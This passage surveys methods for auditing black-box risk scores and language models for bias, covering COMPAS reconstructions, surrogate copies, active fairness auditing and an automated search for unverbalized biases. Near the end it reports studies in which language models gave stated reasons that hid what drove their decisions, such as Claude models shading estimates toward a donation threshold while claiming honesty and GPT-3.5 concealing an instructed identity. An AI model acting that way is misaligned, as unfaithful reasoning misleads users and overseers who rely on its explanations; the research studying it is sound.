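Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS despite the missing answers. COMPAS calculates a raw score and then converts it to the 1–10 scale by comparing it with the scores of a local population. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the raw score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal involvement, substance abuse, and education and work. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues could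 calculate only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind a separate score for violent reoffending.

Rudin and colleagues relied on the lowest score at each age. If the subscales can raise the score but never lower it, the lowest-scoring 30-year-old should be someone with no points on any subscale and no earlier arrests, whose score reflects age alone. They therefore plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points.

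This edge was a curve that flattened with age, not the straight line it would be if the formula in the guide were exact. The general score fell by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.033 per year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. The violence score fell much faster among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 per year up to about age 22 and by 0.070 per year from then until about 35.

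The reconstruction itself assumes that COMPAS adds up a separate contribution from each input, and that only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. It also assumes that, for most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this last assumption for criminal involvement, but they had no data on education and work or on substance abuse. If every 18-year-old in the data had some points for lacking qualifications or a job, the lower edge at 18 would include those points, and the score would seem to fall faster with age than it does. The curves are also based on only 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

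### Predicting the rest with and without race

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left. They trained each model once without race and once with it, and measured the root mean squared error:

| Type of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
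|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by 2% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They present this as a hypothesis, since only the company can check it.

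However, a small change in prediction error can occur even when the gap between groups is considerable. In the invented score that equals one answer, the average scores of the two groups differ by 0.2, yet adding race lowers the student's error only from 0.50 to 0.49, also a 2% reduction. The change is small because scores vary much more within each group than between the group averages. By the same arithmetic, the improvement in the linear model of the general score corresponds to a gap of at least 0.22 between two equally large groups. A gap of 0.22 is as much as being four years younger adds to the score of someone under 33.

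Answers missing from the audit data could produce the whole gap, so this rough estimate does not show that COMPAS uses race. But the table is only weak evidence that Black and White defendants with the same recorded features got the same scores.

### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk label came from a logistic regression that adjusted for age, criminal history and other features. Rudin and colleagues repeated it on slightly different data and also found a large effect of race, but they reject the conclusion. One reason is that ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band alike. (Rudin and colleagues' first version wrongly described this as a straight-line effect of age.)

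The age bands matter because Black defendants in the data were younger. Their median age at assessment was 27, compared with 33 for White defendants. If they were also younger within a band, part of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race. For people under 33, an average difference of three years within a band would create a false racial gap of about 0.17 in the general raw score.

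This is a good objection to ProPublica's estimate, but it does not explain Tan and colleagues' result. Their student model let the effect of age follow a flexible curve, and being Black still raised the score. The missing answers are a more serious objection to additive copies like theirs. This objection undermines the claim that COMPAS uses race, but not the claim that defendants who were alike on the recorded features got different scores depending on their race.

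Rudin and colleagues also argue that age can produce the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. The gap for COMPAS was about 22 points in ProPublica's figures, so age may explain part of that gap, but this comparison leaves the rest unexplained.

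equivant had criticised the regression from the start. Its *Response to ProPublica* called ProPublica's models "misspecified", and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the regression on the grounds that it had adjusted for differences in reoffending. That defence, from July 2016, does not address the problem with the age bands, which Rudin and colleagues raised later.

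Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to Rudin and colleagues on the company's behalf in 2020. They wrote that the practitioners' guide contained "a clearly informal description" of the violence score and was not meant to explain how the company transforms its variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that the guide prints an equation. They took the company's reply as a sign that they were right about the curved effect of age.

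Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the lower edge of the scores followed criminal history somewhat more clearly. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history is therefore less secure.

The two sides are closer on how many inputs the score has. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to the common statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, because most of those items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them.

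Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using the scores has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, a county could give an auditor the missing answers and the formula, and the auditor would not need to reconstruct the score from its lower edge.

### Equally accurate copies that disagree about race

Even when age is not in dispute, an auditor who trains a single student model sees only one of many possible copies. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose examining every copy of a chosen type that is nearly as accurate as a reference model. They call this collection a *Rashomon set*, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

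To measure how much a copy relies on race, the auditor randomly swaps people's recorded race, calculates the copy's average error, and divides it by the error before the swap. A value of 1 means the copy does not rely on race, and 2 means its error doubles. The auditor then reports the lowest and highest values in the whole set of copies.

Three copies of the invented questionnaire score show how wide the range can be:

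| Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Average squared error | Reliance on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.16 |

An auditor who accepts any copy with an error within 5% of the best would accept all three, although one ignores race and another shows a gap twice as large as the real one. The range of gaps across these copies is wider than the 95% confidence interval, which would run from about 0.175 to 0.225 with 6,000 people. The confidence interval is the right way to describe how average scores differ between groups, but the range across copies is more relevant to how the hidden model works, because that model need not resemble the copy with the lowest error.

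Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, using a flexible class of models to predict its scores. COMPAS does not take race as an explicit input, so they wanted to know how much it might rely on race or sex through other information. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though they could still have a smaller effect. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate copies relies on these characteristics exactly as much as COMPAS does. Such a copy may not exist when important answers are missing from the audit data.

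*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to missing features. Suppose one unrecorded answer divides defendants into two types, and the true model works differently for each. A formula that is right for one type will make errors when the auditor applies it to everyone. The auditor decides how large those errors could plausibly be and includes every copy with errors up to that size. The auditor also allows for the possibility that the recorded features are distributed differently in the two types. The resulting range is wider when the missing information could have a stronger effect.

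Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four data sets, including COMPAS records. They replaced the real outcomes with predictions from two known decision trees and hid which tree applied to each person. The range contained a feature's true importance in more than 80% of trials, as intended. But the researchers gave the method the true strength of the hidden information, which an auditor would have to guess.

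The researchers also used the method to find how much missing information it would take to overturn a conclusion. In data on loan repayment, one external credit score seemed essential because every nearly optimal model relied on it. The best model was correct 71% of the time. Once they allowed for missing information strong enough to admit models with 68% accuracy, some of the admitted models did not use the credit score. An auditor could do the same for a high-risk label and report how strong the missing answers would have to be before a copy no longer needed race.

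### When race contributes nothing to the student

If race contributes nothing to the student model's predictions, the curve for race is flat, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the score has no racial bias. This test fails when a recorded proxy absorbs the effect of race, and it can also fail when race is the only recorded feature.

Suppose instead that 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes in the questionnaire example, and that the company adds 0.2 to the score of everyone in group B. The average score is then 0.6 in both groups, and the student's race curve is flat. Yet the model uses race directly and penalises every member of group B, because each of them scores 0.2 higher than a member of group A who gave the same answer.

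Opposite effects, such as a penalty for Black men and an equal advantage for Black women, can also cancel out even when no data are missing. The auditor would have to look at the pairwise term for race and sex to find them.

The Chicago police score is a real example of a flat curve for race, which is reasonable evidence that race was not a direct input, as the police stated. It does not show that the score was accurate for every racial group. If race contributes to the outcome model but not to the student, the score overstates the recorded risk for some groups relative to others, and an auditor who looked only at the student would miss this.

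## Building copies by querying the model

An auditor who can query a model invents applicants or patients, collects the model's outputs and trains a student model to reproduce them. The auditor writes every input, so there are no missing values to guess, unless the owner's system adds inputs of its own, such as a credit report.

### Choosing the inputs

Features in real records are often correlated. Older defendants have had more time to accumulate offences, so the records contain few young people with long criminal histories, and a student model has little evidence for separating the effect of age from that of criminal history. If two features in a linear student have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be without the correlation. With *r* = 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so the auditor needs more than five times as many records for the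 same precision. An auditor who writes the inputs can remove the correlation by drawing each feature independently, so that the student's estimated effect for a proxy can't include the effect of race.

The auditor can also query more rare cases than a random sample would contain. If 2% of applicants belong to a group, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 100 members. Inventing 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members instead reduces the standard error of the estimated gap between the two groups by a factor of about 3.6.

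Drawing features independently, though, produces some people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job, and the student learns the model's outputs for them along with those for realistic people. It also removes the correlations that let proxies disadvantage a group, such as the one between income and distance in Staples' pricing. To find out who pays more, the auditor would have to run the copy or the original on data from real customers.

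A copy's measured fidelity depends on the inputs too. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested *local* copies, which imitate a model only for inputs similar to one person's. On census data, the copies matched the model much less closely near that person than on average across the whole neighbourhood, because most sampled inputs lay farther away, where agreement was closer. In *LAMP* (2026), Chen, Ko and colleagues build local copies of a language model by asking it for the reasons behind an answer, varying the weight of each reason and recording how the answer changes. A hiring auditor would want high fidelity for realistic applicants close to the cut-off, where a small error can change the decision.

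### Race in estimates of kidney function

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) built copies of 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One experiment concerned kidney function, which doctors estimate from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Overestimating a Black patient's kidney function can delay diagnosis and treatment. Medical societies have since rejected the adjustment, and the 2021 version of the equation leaves race out.

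The researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They simulated 20,000 patients, drawing age, sex, creatinine and race independently. The creatinine levels covered both healthy and abnormal values, and each sex and each race (White or Black) made up half of the sample.
2. They described each patient in a short prompt, such as a 58-year-old White woman with a creatinine level of 0.8 mg/dL, and asked each language model for one estimate.
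3. They fitted a student model with the same form as the medical equation:

estimate = μ × (creatinine term) × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can estimate each factor. If race has no effect, ε is 1.

| | Factor for Black patients (ε) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149 to 1.158 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224 to 1.230 |
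| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005 to 1.010 |
| Rejected 2009 equation | 1.159 | 1.144 to 1.170 |

GPT-4's estimates contained almost exactly the rejected adjustment, and Claude's contained a larger one. With a factor of 1.227, an estimate of 52 for a White patient becomes 64 for an otherwise identical Black patient, crossing the usual chronic kidney disease threshold of 60. Gemini's factor is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

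Matched pairs would have revealed the same bias, but the copy also shows the effects of the other inputs. In an experiment on heart disease with 20 risk factors, Gemini's risk estimate fell slightly as uric acid rose, although medical research links high uric acid to higher risk.

A student model can only show effects that its formula allows. Han and colleagues also tested estimates of lung capacity, where doctors have likewise abandoned adjustments for race, and fitted separate student models for men and women. GPT-4 estimated 0.162 litres less for Black women than for White women, but only 0.013 litres less for Black men than for White men. A single model with one race term for both sexes would have given a difference of about 0.09 litres, which is too small for women and too large for men. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can miss bias if the auditor leaves out an important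 input or chooses too simple a formula.

The student models of kidney function explained 84% to 96% of the variation. The language models' answers clustered around certain values, while the students' predictions were smooth. Han and colleagues consider this smoothness an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants a stable calculator. But an auditor loses information, because a patient receives the language model's answer and not the smoothed one.

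The heart-disease copies were also tested on 357,113 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The copy of GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical equation did. This is weak evidence that the copy matches GPT-4, because a copy can predict real outcomes better than the original if it averages out the original's erratic answers.

### A language model as the auditor

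Han and colleagues chose the queries and the formula themselves. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, left both to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They used data from 11,749 patients in an international stroke trial to train four kinds of model: logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network and an additive model. They trained each kind once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency. From each of these eight models they made three flawed versions, adding one flaw to each:

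- **An under-predicted subgroup.** They lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision. These subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients.
- **A reversed risk factor.** They made a factor that raises the risk, such as age, lower it instead.
- **An implausible step.** They raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above an arbitrary cut-off, such as an age of 69.

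The first kind of flaw has the same form as a bias that affects only a subgroup, and two of the eight subgroups were women with a particular symptom.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code and call a function that returned the model's log-odds for any patients it invented, but it had no access to patient records or, in these runs, to the models' internals. Its task was to produce a student model and a list of problems. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 runs of code.

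The student models were sums of simple terms, such as a fixed amount for each year of age above 70. On patients who had joined the trial later, they explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the audited models' log-odds (mean R² = 0.976). Fidelity was highest for logistic regression (0.995) and lowest for neural networks (0.941). The researchers' own simpler additive model reached 0.959. However, GPT-6 Astra's students had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the researchers' model, so they are hard to understand quickly. Access to the weights made little difference. For the two unmodified neural networks, R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

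GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so there are only 24 independent results, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. It searched combinations of up to three conditions for subgroups with unusual predictions, checked the direction of each established risk factor, and looked for large steps. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script the list of risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to identify the risk factors from its own knowledge.

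### What the failed reports were

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had fixed a check in advance. A reported subgroup or step had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to move a 50% risk to 56%, and a reported reversal had to hold on average. Of the 1,089 reports that the check could handle, 655 (60%) failed. The researchers then examined the failures:

| Kind of report | Passed | Failed: real but small | Failed: true of some patients | Failed: not found |
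|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real in the model. Boosted trees and the additive model make predictions that rise and fall in many small steps, and GPT-6 Astra listed these steps as problems. The small steps had a median size of 0.15, enough to move a 50% risk to 54%. Another 79 reports were wrong about the model's average behaviour but right for at least 5% of patients. Liu and Yang could not find the other 164 reported problems, which made up 15% of all checkable reports. They chose these categories after seeing the results, and the "real but small" category has no minimum size, so it includes steps too small to matter.

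The subgroup reports are the most relevant to a bias audit, but their results look better in the table than they are. At least 24 of the 34 reports that passed described a planted subgroup. Of the reports that didn't describe one, at most about a third passed.

The order of the list helped, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. But GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unmodified models, and the first one passed the check in only 6. Three-quarters of the models in this experiment had a planted flaw. If only one model in ten had such a flaw and the rates stayed the same, only about one in nine of the first-listed problems would be a flaw of that kind. The auditor can check each report with further queries, as Liu and Yang recommend, without patient outcomes.

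An accurate description of a model can still describe patients poorly. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unmodified models that it considered unexpected. Of these, 11% held among the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After the researchers dropped the relationships that the training data did not support, 33% of the rest held. A simple regression search reached 30% after the same check.

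### How a faithful copy can miss a bias

An R² of 0.976 may seem to leave little room for a hidden bias. The formula shows otherwise:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs)

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants log-odds of approval with a variance of 1, and subtracts 1 from the log-odds of everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants. A student model that reproduces everything except this penalty is off by 1 for the subgroup and exact for everyone else. Its average squared error is 0.02 × 1² = 0.02, so its R² is about 0.98, higher than the average in Liu and Yang's study. Yet the penalty it misses lowers a subgroup member's chance of approval from 50% to 1/(1 + *e*) ≈ 27%.

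In general, missing a bias lowers R² by the subgroup's share of the population times the square of the shift, divided by the variance. With a variance of 1:

| Subgroup's share | Shift in log-odds | R² if the copy misses only this | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 2% | −1 | 0.98 | 27% |
| 0.5% | −1 | 0.995 | 27% |
| 1% | −2 | 0.96 | 12% |
| 10% | −0.3 | 0.991 | 43% |

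More queries from the same population don't solve this. If the student's formula has no term for the subgroup, R² stays at about 0.98 however much data the auditor collects.

The auditor can find the bias by looking at where the copy's errors fall. Suppose its other errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Among 5,000 random queries, about 100 concern members of the subgroup, so the standard error of their average error is 0.015. An average error of 1 is unmistakable if the auditor calculates it for that subgroup. An auditor who doesn't know which subgroup to check can apply subgroup search methods to the copy's errors.

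### Copies that fit some groups less well

A copy can also misstate the gap between two large groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a simple rule about this. If the error is the copy's output minus the model's, then:

gap in the copy − gap in the model = (average error in group A) − (average error in group B)

Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 points. A copy makes the same decisions, except that it also approves a further 6% of group B, which reduces the gap to 14 points. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the copy still agrees with the model on 99.4% of decisions. If the copy were instead wrong about a fifth of group B, but with equally many errors in each direction, it would reproduce the gap exactly. An auditor who wants to know the gap should therefore check the average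 signed error in each group as well as the overall fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how often copies agreed with the original model for different groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, then copied them with additive models and small decision trees. The largest gap was in the bar exam data, which had five racial groups, where an additive copy of a neural network agreed with the network 13.5 percentage points less often for the worst-fitting group than on average. In the other three data sets, which had two groups each, the gap was never more than 1.5 points. The worst-fitting group was not always the minority. Giving each group equal weight in the training data for the decision trees rarely helped.

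Medical explanations can have the same weakness. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites research that found two popular methods for explaining individual predictions had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) points out that a doctor who relied on such explanations could make systematically worse decisions for one group.

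Distilling a model to save computing time can also change its bias. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) distilled a model with 53 million parameters into one with 8,546 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The smaller model kept 99.5% of the original's accuracy, but its *equalized-odds gaps* changed. An equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between groups in how often a model correctly identifies high earners or wrongly labels others as high earners. The gap between racial groups grew from 0.431 to 0.490, while the gap between the sexes shrank slightly, from 0.093 to 0.080.

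The racial result is uncertain. The share of Black high earners whom the models identified rose from 47.4% to 63.2%, or from 9/19 to 12/19, so the whole change probably comes from three people. Dey and Kumar also trained the student only once. Their figures show that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar gaps, but they are poor evidence that distillation tends to widen racial gaps.

Fasth and Singh (2025) argue in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* that small student models tend to learn simpler, more superficial patterns than their teachers. This increases errors in groups where those patterns are misleading, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

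A model's owner can also supply a copy that is misleadingly fair, so auditors should build their own.

### Finding the largest and smallest possible gap

Copies that fit the model's answers equally well can differ in the gap they show between groups, so *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) looks for the copies with the most extreme gaps. Its method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), resembles Fisher and colleagues' use of Rashomon sets, except that the auditor can keep querying the model to rule copies out.

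They first tested it on a model that scores online comments for toxicity. For each group, they measured the model's AUC, here the probability that it gives a toxic comment about that group a higher score than a harmless one. The bias is the difference between two groups' AUCs, for example between comments about White people and comments about Black people. The auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 comments whose groups and true labels are known, and proceeds as follows:

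1. Query the model on one comment from each combination of group and label.
2. Train two student models, both of which have to reproduce every score received so far to within 0.01. Subject to that condition, train one to have the largest possible gap between the groups and the other to have the smallest. The midpoint between the two gaps is the current estimate.
3. Have both students score the rest of the pool, and query the model on the 16 comments where their scores differ most. The method adjusts this choice to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
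4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two gaps are close enough together or the budget runs out.

Suppose one student scores a comment at 0.2 and the other scores it at 0.8. If the model returns 0.8, the first student no longer fits the model's answers, and the auditor has to look for a new one, whose gap may be less extreme. The auditor would probably have learned little from a comment that both students scored at 0.8.

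Hartmann and colleagues planted a gap of about 0.14 in the toxicity model by training it on partly falsified labels. They then audited GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies and whose AUCs for men and women differed by only about 0.02 to 0.045. They counted the queries needed before the average error of the estimated gap fell below a target:

| Method | Toxicity model, error 0.02 | Toxicity model, error 0.05 | GPT-4.1-mini, error 0.02 | GPT-4.1-mini, error 0.05 |
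|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Two extreme students, queries not targeted | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Balanced random sample, no students | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |

For the toxicity model, a balanced random sample needed 41 times as many queries as BAFA to reach an error of 0.02. Most of the saving came from the student models, and choosing which comments to query cut the number by a further factor of about three. The students probably help because they predict scores for comments that the auditor has not queried. The ratio of 41 is uncertain because the random sample's 95% interval ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

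The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini. During roughly the first 100 queries, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling. An error of 0.02 is large compared with a true gap of 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reached this target still could not reliably distinguish a small bias from none.

A real auditor doesn't know the true gap and has to estimate the error from how far apart the two students' gaps are. This worked for the toxicity model, where the true gap lay between the students' gaps at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell in that range only 33% to 37% of the time, though it was usually close. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the students, which were versions of BERT, a much smaller language model. They warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

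They also trained a single ordinary copy of the toxicity model to see how quickly it would reproduce the bias. After a few hundred queries, the copy's scores and rankings agreed closely with the original's. By then it often had the direction of the gap right, but the size was still far off. It matched the true gap only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. BAFA could estimate the gap sooner because its students only have to narrow the range of possible gaps and identify which comments are worth querying.

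BAFA saves queries but takes more computing time. The audits took about four hours each on average on a high-end graphics processor, mostly for retraining the two student models after every round. That is worthwhile if queries are expensive or the model's owner limits their number. For many language models, queries are cheap, and an auditor could send a few thousand more instead. In either case, measuring a gap in AUC requires true labels, which an auditor of hiring or lending decisions often lacks.

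## Finding biases nobody named in advance

A matched-pair test measures only the effect of what the auditor chooses to vary, so an audit that varies names will never reveal that a lender's model penalises clumsy English. A student model shows effects only for features that someone recorded, and free text such as a résumé or personal statement has no fixed list of features. FairTest could pick out unexpected labels from an image tagger, but the researchers still had to specify race as the attribute to compare.

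In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of which biases to test for. Their pipeline looks for *unverbalized biases*, attributes that systematically change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasons. It uses a second language model to propose attributes that might affect those decisions, then tests each one on matched pairs. The pipeline needs only query access.

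### From 30 documents to a list of concepts

The researchers audited seven language models on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, the pipeline works as follows:

1. **Cluster the documents.** Software converts each document into numbers that represent its meaning, sorts the documents into 10 clusters, and takes 3 from each.
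2. **Propose concepts.** OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 documents and lists concepts, such as gender or formality, that a biased person might use. For each concept, it writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for removing or reversing it.
3. **Write the pairs.** GPT-4.1-mini follows both instructions on each document, which produces a matched pair.
4. **Discard confounded concepts.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 according to how well they isolate it. The concept stays only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
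5. **Discard openly cited concepts.** The audited model reasons in writing about the original documents before deciding. If more than 30% of its responses cite a concept as a reason, the pipeline drops that concept.
6. **Test the rest** on growing samples of pairs.

Because o3 never sees the audited model's decisions, it cannot pick concepts that merely happen to fit them.

The fourth step removed 235 of 556 concepts (42%), including 65% of those for hiring, because changing only one thing in a résumé is difficult. The pairs for school prestige, for example, often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower-level degree from a community college. The pairs for age gave the older applicant a much longer work history. None of the age pairs was acceptable, so the pipeline could not use them to test for age bias.

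### Testing in stages

Testing every concept on every document would take a lot of computation, so the pipeline starts with about 200 documents and roughly doubles the sample at each stage. It runs McNemar's test after each stage. Testing many concepts and testing each one repeatedly both increase the chance of false alarms.

The pipeline uses a Bonferroni correction to account for testing many concepts at once. For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 68 of the 152 concepts dropped out because the model already cited them, which left 84. The significance threshold for each remaining concept is therefore 0.05/84 ≈ 0.0006, which corresponds to an estimate 3.43 standard errors from zero.

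For the repeated looks, the pipeline uses the O'Brien–Fleming method, which statisticians developed for clinical trials. It demands very strong evidence early on and relaxes as data accumulate:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

Here *z* is the 3.43 from the Bonferroni step, *t* is the fraction of the documents used so far, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. With 800 of the 2,500 applications, *t* is 0.32, so an estimate must be at least 3.43/√0.32 ≈ 6.1 standard errors from zero.

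| Applications used | Standard errors required | p-value required |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.1 | 6 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 400 | 8.6 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 800 | 6.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,490 | 4.4 | 0.000009 |
| 2,191 | 3.7 | 0.0002 |
| 2,500 | 3.4 | 0.0006 |

Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority. After 1,490 applications the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the pipeline stopped testing and reported the effect.

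The formula as written gives an error rate slightly above the intended 0.0006. The last stage alone accounts for the full 0.0006, and the earlier stages add a little more. The total is at most twice the intended rate, so the excess hardly matters for a p-value as small as Claude's.

The pipeline also drops a concept if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two stopping rules cut the cost by about a third. The whole study took 3.9 million requests and cost $5,043, or about $97 per reported bias.

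### Comparing decisions with stated reasons

For each discordant pair, GPT-5-mini checks whether the audited model's reasoning cites the concept. The pipeline drops the concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of these pairs. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly compared how strongly a concept affects a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mention it.

One loan application came from a janitor named Andre Thompson, who gave his income as $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, calling the income implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, calling the income strong. A single pair could differ by chance because the model's answers were partly random, but over 1,490 pairs the model approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often. Its reasoning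 cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

The 30% rule can make a model seem to disclose the influence of an attribute such as gender less often than it does, because some discordant pairs result from randomness and involve no influence to disclose. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted women to university 4.3 points more often than men over 1,290 pairs. The p-value implies about 205 discordant pairs, of which roughly 130 favoured the woman and 75 the man, a net difference of 55. The model cited gender in 10.9% of the discordant pairs, or about 22. If gender changed the decision in all 22, the model might have disclosed its influence up to 40% of the time (22 of 55). For Claude Sonnet 4 and ethnicity, the same calculation gives about 3%, so the reasoning almost never revealed the effect.

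A model can also leave out a reason when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to respond to political statements as a radical Republican. This raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and its reasoning mentioned the political identity 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the identity, its rate of agreement rose by 39 points and its reasoning never mentioned the identity.

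More recent models also give misleading reasons. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they reached that side, while claiming in their reasoning to be honest. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million when the threshold was 40 million. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote that they were aiming for the donation.

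Betley and colleagues sort responses by whether they admit a bias, mention a possible one, don't mention it, or deny it. This is more informative than a yes-or-no check because falsely denying a bias is more misleading than not mentioning it. But they themselves chose which values to test, so their method does not replace an automated search.

### Effects in hiring, lending and admissions

The pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases, with an average size of 3.4 points. The table gives the number of models with each kind of effect and the range of effect sizes:

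| Task | Favoured women | Favoured minorities | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 (2.8–5.1 points) | 5 of 7 (2.7–5.1) | Spanish ability: 1 model (4.0) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 (1.5–2.8) | 2 of 7 (2.0–6.0) | English proficiency: 3 models (2.1–4.8); formal tone: 2 models (3.3–4.4) |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 (2.6–6.0) | 4 of 7 (2.6–5.8) | None |

Some of the 52 results are versions of the same problem. All six of GPT-4.1's results in hiring, for example, concern either gender or race, signalled in slightly different ways.

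The gender and race effects in hiring match those Karvonen and Marks found by hand with the same résumés. Finding them was an easy test for the pipeline, because the prompt told o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes. The language effects are better evidence that the pipeline can find something unexpected. In one case, Gemma 3 12B rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors, citing the applicant's low credit score, but approved the same application with the same score when it was written in flawless English. An audit that only varied names would miss this effect, which could put many immigrants at a disadvantage.

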